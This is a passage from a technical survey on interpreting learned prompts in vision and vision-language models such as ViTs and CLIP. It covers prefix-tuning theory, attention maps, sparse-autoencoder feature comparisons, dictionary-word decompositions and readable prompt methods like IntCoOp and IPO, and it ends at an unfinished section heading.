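For two ordinary tokens j and k, the ratio of the attention they receive from token i is exp(s_ij)/exp(s_ik), which doesn't depend on the prompts. If the class token gives a beak twice as much attention as a reed in some head of layer one, it will do so whatever prompts are inserted there. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) builds a theory of the limits of prompting on this fact. Prompts in a layer scale down token i's attention to every ordinary token by the same factor, 1 − λ_i, and mix in u_i. With one prompt, u_i is a constant vector, and the image can only affect how much of it is added. With p prompts, u_i is a weighted average of p constant vectors.

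Petrov and colleagues confirmed both points in the first layer of LLaMA, a language model. They also observed that attention was divided among the prefix vectors in nearly the same proportions whatever the input, so a longer prefix used little of the freedom it has in principle. They suggest that each vector's two functions conflict, because the same numbers determine both how much attention it attracts and what it adds. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) therefore proposes separating the prefix from attention.

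To test how this affects learning, they trained very small transformers on lists of digits. One model, with a single layer and a single head, learned to sort in ascending order. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a trained prefix reached 0% because the model still attended to the smallest digits first. A second model, with four heads, was trained equally on four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one, and adding two. Its input didn't indicate which task to do, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. Training a prefix for one task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%, because the model already had the skills and the constant vector only had to select one.

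A deeper model trained on the same four tasks could also learn a combination of skills from a prefix. It reached 93% accuracy on sorting in ascending order and then adding one, which wasn't among those tasks, but only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. With a rank-1 LoRA update, a four-layer model learned this counting task with 92% accuracy. A prefix with the same number of parameters failed completely, so parameter count can't explain the difference.

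The rule about attention ratios applies only when a layer's input stays the same. In a deep network, prompts in the first layer change that layer's output, so the second layer computes its queries and keys from different vectors, and its attention ratios can change. Petrov and colleagues worked this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. The new second-layer score for a pair of tokens is the old score, scaled down, plus terms that each involve at most one of the two tokens' original contents. Full fine-tuning can also change how the two tokens' contents interact. Real networks have further processing between the layers, which makes a prompt's effect harder to characterise.

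VPT-Shallow departs from the theory in another way. In the language models that Petrov and colleagues studied, tokens attend only to earlier tokens, so a prefix at the start never receives information from the text. In a ViT, every token, including the prompts, attends to every other. After layer one, a shallow prompt therefore contains information from the image, and its contribution to layer two is no longer constant. VPT-Deep avoids this by discarding the updated prompts after each layer, so the formula with constant vectors holds in every layer.

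It's an open question how far the negative results carry over to large vision models. The toy prefix couldn't learn to count digits, but in Han and colleagues' experiments VPT counted the objects in computer-generated scenes with 68.2% accuracy, against 55.4% for full fine-tuning. The difference may be that a backbone trained on ImageNet-21k already represents something close to number, which the prompts bring out. That may well be right, but the theory is hard to test on a real backbone because nobody has a list of the skills it contains. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly studied toy problems. They also left open whether a prefix could in principle be found for any behaviour, and their follow-up, *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024), concludes that this is possible. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*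 (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a prompt as evidence given to a model that predicts by Bayes' rule. It finds limitations that only changing the weights can overcome, which is closer to the conclusion of Petrov and colleagues' first paper.

### Many different prompts for one task

Many different sets of visual prompts can adapt a model to the same task, so even with a perfect method for reading prompts, we wouldn't know which set to read.

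The simplest case is reordering. Both sums over the prompts in the formula come out the same in any order, and the rest of each layer works on every token separately. Since VPT's prompts carry no position information, swapping prompt 3 and prompt 40 leaves the class token's final vector unchanged. Jia and colleagues note the same of moving the whole block of prompts behind the patches. Fifty shallow prompts have 50! ≈ 3 × 10⁶⁴ equivalent orders, and in VPT-Deep one can reorder each layer's set independently. (CoOp's vectors don't have this freedom, because CLIP's text encoder adds a position embedding to each.)

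Deep prompts can also change in value without any effect. Before computing keys and values, a ViT layer normalises each token by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. Tripling every entry of a deep prompt, or adding 5 to every entry, therefore gives the same key and value, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. So the length of a deep prompt vector and its Euclidean distance to other vectors have no meaning. For shallow prompts, this holds only in layer one, because the unnormalised vector also carries over to layer two.

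These differences are harmless in a sense, since one could put two sets of prompts into a standard order and scale before comparing them. Reordering the starting values makes training end with a reordered set, so the final vectors depend on the start. An ensemble experiment by Jia and colleagues suggests that prompts trained from different random starts also differ in what they do. For each task, the researchers trained five sets of prompts with different random seeds and combined the five models' predictions. On the geometric tasks, the combination scored 59.6%, while the single runs averaged 54.9% and the best scored 57.8%. Combining models that always agree would gain nothing, so the runs must have made different mistakes.

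The classification head also differs between runs, but it can't easily account for this. With a new head and no prompts, combining five runs raised average accuracy on these tasks by only 0.8 points, compared with 4.7 for VPT-Deep. The evidence is still indirect, because Jia and colleagues compared accuracies, not the vectors themselves. It fits the sensitivity to starting values reported in *Revisiting the Power of Prompt for Visual Tuning* and is a reason to check any interpretation of a visual prompt against a second training run.

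### Attention maps and heat maps

Because the vectors can't be read directly, researchers have looked at pictures of what the adapted model attends to. In *Visual Fourier Prompt Tuning*, Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024) say that visual prompts have lacked a clear and explainable representation, and offer attention maps as a way to understand them. Their method, VFPT, makes one change to VPT. It applies a Fourier transform to some of the prompts before they enter a layer, both across the prompts and across the entries of each, and keeps the real part. This raised accuracy on the geometric tasks from 55.0% to 60.2%.

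*Visual Fourier Prompt Tuning* averages the last layer's attention over all heads for one randomly chosen image and finds a bright strip at the prompts for both VPT and VFPT. The paper takes this as a sign that the prompts substantially affect the frozen model. With VFPT, attention was also higher across the whole map, which the paper interprets as better use of global information and connects to VFPT's higher accuracy.

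The bright strip does show that λ is large in that layer, but much of the map doesn't affect the prediction. The map has one row for each token that attends. In the last layer, only the class token goes on to the head, so only its row can affect the class scores, and changing all 196 patch rows would leave the scores the same. A "global" pattern in those rows may reflect something important in earlier layers, but the map doesn't establish that.

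The Fourier transform also explains less than it seems to. Zeng and colleagues describe it as adding frequency information to spatial information. High frequencies in an image correspond to fine detail, but this transform runs along the prompts and along each vector's 768 entries, and neither order corresponds to a direction in the image. Its frequencies therefore don't describe visual detail. The transform also produces ordinary vectors, which plain VPT could have learned directly, so the benefit must come from how it changes training. Zeng and colleagues also tested a fixed linear layer in place of the Fourier transform. It reached 81.0% on ordinary photographs, compared with 81.4% for the Fourier version and 78.5% for the original VPT.

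Han and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which weights a late layer's features by the gradients of a class score and draws the result as a coarse heat map. They compared the maps for VPT and full fine-tuning on photographs that only VPT classified correctly. In one photograph, VPT's map followed the structure of a bicycle. They conclude that prompt tuning directs more of the model's attention to the important regions.

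These examples can't support a general claim, because Han and colleagues selected them by their outcome. There must also be photographs that only full fine-tuning got right, and the fully fine-tuned model's maps might look more sensible on those. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts, since the two models have different backbone weights. Han and colleagues' training experiments are more informative. Accuracy on the geometric tasks was 42.9% when they trained the prompts and the whole backbone together, compared with 56.1% for prompts on a frozen backbone and 48.1% for full fine-tuning without prompts. Adding prompts therefore doesn't improve accuracy by itself, and keeping the backbone frozen seems to matter.

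Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Prompting Reimagined*, tested where in the network prompts are most useful by training a vector to add to the tokens at a single layer and varying the layer. The vector worked best in the early layers of ViTs but in the late layers of convolutional networks, an older design that builds up an image from local features. They relate this to attention distance, the average distance in the image between a token and what it attends to. In a large ViT, this distance was greatest in the early layers, fell until about layer 12 and then rose slightly. Accuracy followed roughly the same pattern. Their vectors change the existing tokens instead of joining the sequence, so the explanation may not apply to VPT. But Jia and colleagues also found that prompts in early layers matter more. If this holds generally, the last layer, where Zeng and colleagues drew their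 maps, is a poor place to look for what prompts do.

### Does high attention mean a large effect?

An attention weight alone doesn't show how much a token changes the output, and for prompts the formula makes this precise. Subtracting h_i, the output without prompts, from the output with them leaves

change_i = λ_i (u_i − h_i).

Attention maps show λ but not the other factor, u − h. Suppose, in one dimension, that h = 2. A prompt with λ = 0.43 and u = 2.1 changes the output by 0.043. Another with λ = 0.05 and u = 10 changes it by 0.4, over nine times as much, although it would look almost dark on the map. Jia and colleagues' fixed random prompts also received a share of the attention, but accuracy stayed about where it was without prompts.

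Language researchers have debated since 2019 whether attention is enough to explain a model. Petrov and colleagues think their experiments suggest that it isn't, because, they say, a prefix changed what the model did without changing its attention. That slightly overstates the result, since the prefix reduced the attention on every ordinary token, though it kept the proportions among them the same. A map that includes the prefix would show this reduction, but it wouldn't show whether the model was now sorting in ascending or descending order.

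The best defence of attention is that its weights are part of the computation, whereas many explanations only estimate what a model did. λ is the exact factor that scales a prompt's contribution. If it is close to zero for every token and head in a layer, the prompts there can have little direct effect, because normalisation limits how large the values can grow. Later layers could still amplify a small change. Attention is therefore better for ruling out an influence than for demonstrating one. Someone who also records the values can compute the change in each layer exactly.

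One can test how the prompts affect the prediction by removing them from one layer and measuring how much the class scores change. This is a cleaner intervention than painting out part of a photograph, because setting λ to zero returns that layer to its pre-trained computation and leaves the image intact. However, the head and the remaining prompts were trained with the removed prompts in place. Zeng and colleagues' study of attention doesn't include this test, so it remains unknown whether the bright strip in the last layer affects the prediction.

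## Comparing a model's concepts before and after prompt learning

An exact formula for a prompt's effect inside an attention layer doesn't show whether the model has come to depend on beaks or feathers. Another approach is to set aside the prompt vectors and compare which concepts are active in CLIP before and after training. Two studies have done this, with results that at first seem contradictory. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) examined the image encoder in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* and found that adaptation mostly reuses features CLIP already had. Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) examined the text side in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* and found that, on average, fewer than two of a class's ten strongest concepts stayed in the top ten after training.

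### Turning CLIP's patches into features

Lim and colleagues' tool, PatchSAE, is a sparse autoencoder for the vectors that come out of layer 11 of the 12 layers in CLIP's ViT-B/16. It processes the class token and each of the 196 patches separately. Leaving out bias terms, it turns a vector z of 768 numbers into 49,152 feature activations h, and then rebuilds z from them:

h = ReLU(W_E z), ẑ = W_D h.

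ReLU sets negative values to zero. (The number of features equals the size of CLIP's vocabulary, but this is a coincidence: it is 64 × 768.) Training minimises

‖ẑ − z‖² + λ · (sum of the activations in h),

where the first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second pushes most activations to zero. After training on about 2.6 million ImageNet samples with λ = 0.00008, an average token had about 149 active features.

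To find out what a feature responds to, Lim and colleagues collected the images that activate it most strongly. One feature responded to Christmas scenes and another to the printed word "MILK", but many rarely active features had no recognisable theme. Features also varied with layer depth. For a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, the top features in layer 11 matched the bridge itself, while those in layers 5 and 8 matched its triangular shape.

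To rank the most frequent features for each class, they counted a feature as active in a patch if its activation exceeded 0.2, then added up its active patches over all training images of that class.

They then tested whether CLIP uses these features. They replaced the output of layer 11 with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network as usual. With all features switched on, ImageNet accuracy was 64.82%, compared with 68.25% for the original CLIP. With all of them off, it was 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Switching off the top features of each class lowered accuracy sharply, whereas switching off a similar number of random features, or of features common to the whole dataset, had little effect until the number was large.

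So the top features of a class carry information that CLIP needs to recognise it. Lim and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping only the top features of a class, and accuracy rose with the number of features kept. This is weaker evidence because the mask seems to depend on the true class of each image, so the choice of features would already reveal part of the answer.

### What MaPLe changed in the image encoder

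The adapted model in this study is MaPLe, which adds learned prompts to the first few layers of CLIP's text and image encoders. As *Few-Shot Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning* (2025) explains, a small trained projection turns the text prompts into image prompts, so training changes both sets together. Because CLIP's own weights stay frozen, Lim and colleagues could use a single SAE, trained on unadapted CLIP, for both models.

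For each of 11 datasets, MaPLe trains on a few images from half of the classes. Lim and colleagues compared the feature rankings of each class in CLIP and MaPLe, and used the top 50 and top 100 values to set the bounds for "high" and "low" activity. These are their results for six of the datasets, averaged over the classes used in training:

| Dataset | High in both | High before, low after | Low before, high after | CLIP accuracy | MaPLe accuracy |
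|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food101 | 11.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 84.85% | 87.26% |
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.88% | 73.80% |
| OxfordPets | 11.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 85.41% | 92.04% |
| Flowers102 | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.32% | 88.07% |
| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.12% | 75.17% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.61% | 73.07% |

In nine of the 11 datasets, fewer than one feature per four classes went from low to high. On Flowers102, the most striking case, accuracy rose by almost 32 points while the top features hardly changed. When Lim and colleagues kept only the top features for some classes, MaPLe still predicted the right flower and CLIP a wrong one, although both models activated much the same features. They conclude that prompts mainly "remap" existing features to classes.

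EuroSAT is the exception. Features related to the class became active, irrelevant ones faded, and features for aerial images stayed high. Lim and colleagues regard this as a first sign that adaptation can also improve what the model detects in an image. However, new features don't necessarily improve accuracy. On the EuroSAT classes left out of MaPLe's training, an average of 2.3 features per class also went from low to high activation, yet accuracy fell from 62.42% to 55.77%.

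### What the SAE could have missed

An SAE trained on unadapted CLIP has no feature for something that CLIP never represented. If MaPLe created a new concept, it would show up as reconstruction error or as a mixture of old features. The finding that adaptation reuses existing features is therefore partly a result of the method. Lim and colleagues addressed this by training a second SAE on MaPLe, and the masking test gave similar results. But that version of MaPLe had been adapted to ImageNet, where its features had barely changed, so EuroSAT would be a harder test.

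The SAE's reconstruction error is also a problem on ImageNet, where passing CLIP through the SAE lowers accuracy by 3.4 points, while MaPLe raises it by 3.9 points on its half of the classes. What the SAE leaves out therefore matters about as much for accuracy as the adaptation it is supposed to explain. This objection is much weaker for Flowers102, where MaPLe's gain is far larger.

### How reliable are the features?

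A comparison of features also depends on whether they correspond to anything stable and recognisable. The best evidence that they do comes from *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), which trained SAEs on all 40 layers of DINOv2 and looked for features that match a category in WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its classes. Of 491,520 features, 479 matched a category almost perfectly, including features for whales, for woodwind instruments, and for sharks and rays. Only 6 of an equal number of random directions did as well, and none of the model's 61,440 original coordinates did. About one feature in a thousand passed, but the test misses recognisable features that don't correspond to a WordNet category, such as one for "striped".

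Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, reached a less favourable result with SAEs that, like PatchSAE, were trained on patches. They cut each image into 16 squares and captioned each square with one model. They then gave a language model the captions and a feature's activations for five images. The language model guessed the feature's concept and used this guess to predict the feature's activations in other images. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

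Across 27 combinations of SAE, image encoder and dataset, the SAEs reconstructed between 89% and 99% of the variance in the patch vectors, but the average score never exceeded 0.43. The patch-level SAEs also did badly on a separate measure of whether a feature stands for a single concept, scoring at most 0.11, while earlier work on whole-image SAEs reported roughly 0.1 to 0.6. The two measures didn't correlate, so at least one must be a poor guide to interpretability.

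Features that score low in this test may still be meaningful, because captions lose visual detail. Chiaburu and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the problem comes from the captions and how much from the SAE. Their check against human judgement covered two features and 14 usable images. They also didn't test CLIP, although they did test SigLIP, a closely related encoder.

Another worry is that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds learn substantially different features, according to *Ablating Archetypes* (2026). *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports milder instability for language models, with a large stable set of features alongside an unstable one. It also found that SAEs trained on a language model with random weights can still get plausible automatic explanations, so a convincing label isn't enough to show that a feature is real. Instability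 across seeds is a bigger problem for a catalogue of CLIP's concepts than for a before-and-after comparison with a single SAE, which measures both models against the same set of features. Still, repeating the analysis with a few more seeds would show whether the counts hold.

The labels are less reliable than the counts. People usually name a feature by looking at the patches where it is most active, but attention has already mixed information from the whole image into those patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced activations in CLIP back to the patches that caused them, which often differed from the most active ones. A feature that seemed to respond to an open mouth was a "roaring face" feature that also depended on the eyes and nose.

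*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much can be learned about a feature from the usual evidence, the images that activate it most. GPT-5.6-Terra was shown these images and asked which of two new images would activate the feature more. On bird photographs with DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, GPT-5.6-Terra was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding images with low activation raised accuracy to 73.0%. Adding pictures reconstructed after turning the feature up and down raised it to 74.8%, though on ImageNet the same addition slightly lowered accuracy.

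There is better evidence that the features influence what a model does. Besides the masking test on CLIP, *VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) removed features from the image encoder of a model that answers questions about pictures. The model had wrongly answered that an elderly person next to a walking frame was sitting, and removing features related to "chair" and "sitting" changed the answer to "standing". Lim, Choi and colleagues report selected case studies, and they warn that a concept can reappear through a related feature after one feature is removed, so removing a single feature may understate how much the concept matters.

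The remapping result holds even if every label is wrong, as long as the same features stay active and the SAE doesn't miss too much. The labels do matter for explaining why MaPLe recognises a particular flower.

### Describing a class with dictionary words

Starting from words avoids having to name features afterwards. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 common words and 5,000 two-word phrases from the captions of a large image collection and encoded each with CLIP's text encoder. SpLiCE then approximates an image's embedding as a weighted sum of a few of these vectors. The weights can't be negative, because it isn't clear what a negative amount of "tiger" would mean. Bhalla and colleagues recommend using 10 to 30 terms, citing earlier research in which people best understood explanations with fewer than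 32 concepts.

Bhalla and colleagues also tested the words by setting the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero on photographs of faces. Accuracy at telling whether a person wore glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender only fell from 97% to 96%. So these words captured something specific in the embedding. However, the reconstructed embeddings were not very close to the originals, and their cosine similarity was often no better than with a dictionary of random vectors. They think this is because CLIP also encodes non-semantic information, which words can't express.

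Kamiya and colleagues applied the same idea to learned prompts and called the result PromptSpLiCE. It doesn't decompose the prompt vectors themselves. It decomposes the class vector that the text encoder produces from the prompt and the class name. They used the 10,000 most frequent single words, including some misspellings. CLIP's text vectors all have a large component in common, so they first subtract the average word vector from the class vector and from every word vector, and scale the results to length one. Then they solve

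minimise ½ ‖Ca − z‖² + λ · (sum of the weights in a), with every weight in a at least zero,

where z is the class vector, the columns of C are the word vectors, and λ = 0.01. They do this once for the starting prompt, "a photo of a" plus the class name, and once for the prompt after CoOp training. Both fits use the same dictionary, so the weights are directly comparable.

For each class, they looked at the ten words with the largest weights. The table shows how many stayed in the top ten, how many fell below rank 100, and how many rose into the top ten from below rank 100.

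| Dataset | Stayed in top 10 | Fell below 100 | Rose from below 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 0.3 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| DTD | 0.8 | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| ImageNet | 1.9 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| StanfordCars | 2.5 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| OxfordPets | 3.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Average of all 11 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

For EuroSAT's class "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" dropped out of the top ten concepts, and "defend" and "baseman" entered. Other classes changed less. The class for a 2012 Fiat convertible kept "fiat" and "convertible" but gained "poles" and "typewriter", and Caltech101's "watch" kept "watches" and "smartwatch" but gained "patent" and "bathtub".

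The nearest-word lookup showed almost no change when CoOp starts from "a photo of a". PromptSpLiCE suggests that the class vectors from the text encoder can still change a lot, which fits Khashabi and colleagues' argument about small differences at the input.

### Why "baseman" may not mean anything

The ten displayed words are a small fraction of the roughly 450 that each learned prompt needs, at λ = 0.01, to reach a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original vector. SpLiCE's recommended range is far lower, at 10 to 30 terms, and Kamiya and colleagues say that 450 terms are not a concise explanation. They didn't measure how much of the vector the top ten account for.

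The fit can also swap similar words. Suppose the vectors for "crops" and "farmland" were nearly identical. A weight of 0.3 on either word would give almost the same reconstruction at the same penalty, so a tiny change in the class vector could move all the weight from one to the other. This would appear in the table as one concept lost and another gained. Kamiya and colleagues acknowledge that their counts mix real changes with this instability. A control would help, such as refitting the untrained class vector after adding a little noise and counting how many of its top ten words remain.

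Similar words can't explain the change from "farmland" to "baseman", but a shift common to all classes might. All classes share CoOp's prompt, so suppose training adds the same vector d to every class vector. An image f's similarity to every class then changes by the same amount, f · d. If the similarities were 0.30 and 0.25 and f · d is −0.10, they become 0.20 and 0.15. The difference is still 0.05, and CLIP's formula depends only on differences, so the prediction stays the same even though every class would get new words. This is approximate because it ignores the rescaling of each vector to length one.

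There is a hint of this in the examples, since "baseman" also rose into the top ten for DTD's class "lined". Baseball players seem unlikely to be related to both crop land and lined surfaces, so the word may instead reflect something that CoOp training does to class vectors in general. Subtracting the average class vector before the fit would remove any shift common to all classes, but Kamiya and colleagues subtract the average of the dictionary instead.

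They offer a geometric reason why words unrelated to the class might rise. If one could adjust the weight of word j directly, its effect on the similarity between image f and class vector z would be proportional to

f · c_j − s (z · c_j),

where c_j is the word's vector and s is the current similarity f · z. Take z = (1, 0) and f = (0.8, 0.6), so s = 0.8. A word at (1, 0), parallel to the class vector, has an effect of 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, because lengthening a vector doesn't turn it. A word at (0, 1) has an effect of 0.6. If "farmland" is already close to the class vector, more of it therefore does little, and a word pointing in a different direction can help more. However, CoOp adjusts the prompt vectors and not these weights, so the formula shows which changes would reduce the error and not which ones took place.

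Kamiya and colleagues also measured how much the distribution of weights had changed and how much accuracy CoOp had gained on each of the 11 datasets. The correlation between the two was 0.64 (p = 0.035). With so few datasets, the usual 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.07 to 0.90, and EuroSAT is an outlier, with a gain of 60.3 points. The researchers call the association exploratory.

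All of these results come from one version of CLIP, with a ResNet-50 image encoder, and one CoOp configuration. The study also has no intervention like the one with glasses, so we don't know whether "baseman" contributes anything to recognising crop land.

### Can both findings be true?

CoOp has no prompts in the image encoder, so the same image passes through the same frozen network before and after prompt learning. If someone ran PatchSAE on a CoOp model, every feature would be exactly as active as before. All of CoOp's gain in accuracy has to come from changes to the class vectors on the text side, which can be large even though the image features stay the same.

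Remapping may even consist of changes to the class vectors. These vectors serve as CLIP's classifier weights, so changing them is the most direct way to connect existing features to different classes. MaPLe can do this too, since it has text prompts as well as image prompts. Lim and colleagues found that layer 11 changes little, so the remapping could happen in the last layer of the image encoder or in the text encoder. The ablation experiments in *MaPLe* (2022) support the text encoder as a good candidate. Averaged over 11 datasets, deep prompts on the text side alone worked better than deep prompts on the image side alone, although linked prompts on both sides worked best.

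The studies also measure change differently. Lim and colleagues sum thousands of patch activations across many images of a class, which smooths out small differences, and they use a dictionary learned from CLIP's own activations. Kamiya and colleagues fit a single vector per class to a fixed list of words chosen for their frequency in captions, and look only at the top ten words. Their method would probably show more turnover even if the underlying changes were equally large.

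Lim and colleagues and PromptSpLiCE both find that EuroSAT changes most, followed by DTD. The figures in Lim and colleagues' table give a correlation of about 0.63 between the number of features that went from low to high and MaPLe's accuracy gain in points, almost the same as PromptSpLiCE's correlation with accuracy. But it falls to about 0.37 without EuroSAT, and Flowers102 had the largest gain with almost no new features. The two could also agree on EuroSAT because neither an SAE trained on ImageNet nor a list of common caption words is well suited to satellite images, and a poor dictionary can make a change look larger than it is.

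### An experiment that would compare them

A fair comparison would use one CLIP backbone and one set of training images for three kinds of adaptation: text prompts only, image prompts only, and MaPLe. The simplest test is to swap encoders, pairing MaPLe's class vectors with the original image encoder and the original class vectors with MaPLe's image encoder. Lim and colleagues compared the two models in several combinations, but always switched both encoders together for the final classification. On Flowers102, CLIP scores 56% and MaPLe 88%. If MaPLe's class vectors reached 85% with the original image encoder, most of the remapping would be on the text side. If they reached only 60%, the remapping would depend on the image encoder or on how well the two encoders match.

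Both sides of the comparison should also use the same dictionary and cutoffs. CLIP's final image and text embeddings have the same number of dimensions, so one could fit both to the same words if one first centres each kind separately, since Bhalla and colleagues found that they lie in different regions of the space. Training each prompt with several random seeds, and refitting each vector with small amounts of noise, would show how much the selected concepts change by chance.

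The last step is to intervene on the class vectors. One could remove the part of the trained "Annual Crop Land" vector that the fit assigns to "baseman" and measure accuracy again. If nothing changes, the word is an artefact of the decomposition. If accuracy drops, one could remove the same part from all of EuroSAT's class vectors at once. This should make little difference if the part is a shift common to all classes, but should still lower accuracy if it separates crop land from the other classes.

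## Putting learned prompts into language

PromptSpLiCE needs about 450 words to reproduce one class vector closely, and most readers would prefer a sentence. To get one, researchers can either constrain the prompt during training so that people can read it, or train an ordinary prompt and have a language model describe it afterwards. Language models write fluently about anything, so a description's fluency is weak evidence that it matches the prompt.

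### Tying one vector to an attribute

Ghosal, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *IntCoOp*, noticed that CLIP matches images to hand-written prompts more strongly when the prompt includes a fitting adjective, as in "green tree frog". They wanted learned prompts to contain such an attribute too. Nobody can write one by hand for every test image, so they trained a small network to predict it:

1. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, names an attribute for each training image.
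2. A two-layer network A takes CLIP's image embedding and outputs 512 numbers. Training minimises the squared distance between these numbers and the attribute's word vector.
3. The prompt for class c becomes h_1, …, h_4, A(image), name of c. The four vectors h are like CoOp's, except that an attention step adjusts them to each image.

Another loss term keeps the encoded prompt for the correct class close to a set of 80 hand-written templates that contain the attribute. IntCoOp also trains visual prompts in the first nine layers of the image encoder, because the frozen encoder's embeddings didn't capture attributes well enough.

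Ghosal and colleagues trained on 16 images from each "base" class, then tested on the base classes and on "novel" classes left out of training. The usual summary is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies a and b, H = 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either accuracy is low. Over ten datasets, the average H was 80.75% for IntCoOp, 79.28% for MaPLe and 73.40% for CoOp. Nearly all of IntCoOp's advantage over CoOp is on novel classes, where IntCoOp averaged 78.2% and CoOp 65.4%. On base classes, IntCoOp averaged 83.8% and CoOp 83.0%.

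Only one of the five vectors before the class name becomes readable. The four context vectors and the visual prompts are still unconstrained. The readable vector adds the same attribute to the prompt for every class, so for a photograph of a tree frog, CLIP compares the image with "green tree frog", "green bullfrog" and "green pizza". The attribute can affect the choice only through the way the text encoder combines it with each name, and reading "green" doesn't show that effect.

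As evidence of interpretability, Ghosal and colleagues report that the predicted vectors have a high cosine similarity to BLIP-2's labels on test images. This shows that the network predicts attributes well, but training also penalized distance from a word. Khashabi and colleagues used the same kind of penalty to make prompts with misleading readings. A better test would replace the predicted vector with the attribute's own word vector and measure whether accuracy stays as high.

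Ghosal and colleagues also trained IntCoOp with attributes swapped between classes, so that a cheese pizza became a "green pizza". H on ImageNet fell by 11 points to 63.27%, which is below CLIP without any training (70.22%). The drop shows that wrong attributes do harm, but not how much correct ones help, because with the swapped attributes two of the three loss terms pushed the prompts towards false descriptions.

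### A language model that writes the prompts

*IPO* (Du, Sun and Snoek, 2024) replaces learned vectors with ordinary text prompts, which GPT-3.5 Turbo writes and revises according to how well CLIP classifies the training images with them. In each round, GPT-3.5 Turbo receives an instruction, another model's descriptions of the training images, and the 20 best prompts so far with their loss and accuracy, then writes five new prompts. After 100 rounds, or 500 candidates, Du and colleagues keep the most accurate prompt. In the experiments with 16 images per class, they left out the image descriptions because these would have made the input too long.

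These are the average accuracies on 11 datasets. CoPrompt, like MaPLe, trains prompts in both of CLIP's encoders.

| Method | 1 image per class: base / novel / H | 16 images per class: base / novel / H |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no training | 69.34 / 74.22 / 71.70 | 69.34 / 74.22 / 71.70 |
| CoOp | 72.08 / 66.71 / 69.29 | 82.69 / 63.22 / 71.66 |
| MaPLe | 70.85 / 71.57 / 71.21 | 82.28 / 75.14 / 78.55 |
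| CoPrompt | 70.44 / 70.11 / 70.27 | 84.00 / 77.23 / 80.48 |
| IPO | 71.76 / 77.00 / 74.29 | 79.92 / 80.51 / 80.21 |

IPO does best on novel classes in both settings. With 16 images, the methods that train vectors do better than IPO on base classes, and CoPrompt is slightly ahead on H. Du and colleagues think gradient-based methods overfit the base classes. That seems plausible, since choosing among 500 sentences leaves much less room for overfitting than adjusting thousands of numbers.

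IPO's prompt goes into CLIP exactly as written, so it needs no translation. But a reader who knows the exact input may still not know why it works. The best example is the prompt for EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images. With a class name filled in, it begins "Analyze the Annual Crop Land vehicles in the satellite image". EuroSAT's classes are types of land, not vehicles. Yet this prompt raised accuracy on novel classes from 64.05% to 82.13%, by far the largest such gain on any dataset. That gain accounts for about 59% of IPO's average improvement over CLIP on novel classes with one training image.

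Du and colleagues removed words from the prompt for Flowers102, "Identify the unique visual features of the [class] flower accurately", to see which ones matter. Removing "flower" lowered H from 76.81% to 71.03%, which makes sense because many flower names are ambiguous, as are "boxer" and "crane", the examples Radford and colleagues give. Removing only "accurately" lowered H to 76.37%, and it's hard to say why an adverb about the task should help. CLIP doesn't carry out instructions, so "Identify" and "accurately" can't work the way they would for a human reader.

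The same experiment removes learned vectors from CoOp and from CoCoOp, a variant whose prompts depend on the image. Du and colleagues conclude that removing them often improves accuracy on novel classes. But the figures for the complete prompts on Flowers102 are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for SUN397, a dataset of scenes. One set of figures was probably copied by mistake, so this comparison isn't reliable.

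### What a readable prompt still has to explain

Patel and colleagues proposed three ways to measure how faithfully words represent a learned prompt: the distance from each vector to its nearest word, and the changes in the model's output and in its accuracy when the words replace the vectors. Prompts made of real words pass all three automatically.

For scrutability they used perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. If the model gives the L words of a prompt the probabilities p_1, …, p_L, then

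perplexity = exp(−(log p_1 + … + log p_L)/L).

Low perplexity does not guarantee that people can make sense of a prompt, because repetitive text has low perplexity just as natural text does. When Patel and colleagues searched for a 15-word prompt and rewarded only low perplexity, the search produced "Options" followed by "Info" over and over, and the model's accuracy was no better than guessing.

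The EuroSAT prompt does well on both criteria because it is grammatical English and CLIP's actual input. But it does not make it easy to understand why the model behaved as it did, a condition that *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* sets for an ideally interpretable prompt.

### Having a model describe its own prompt

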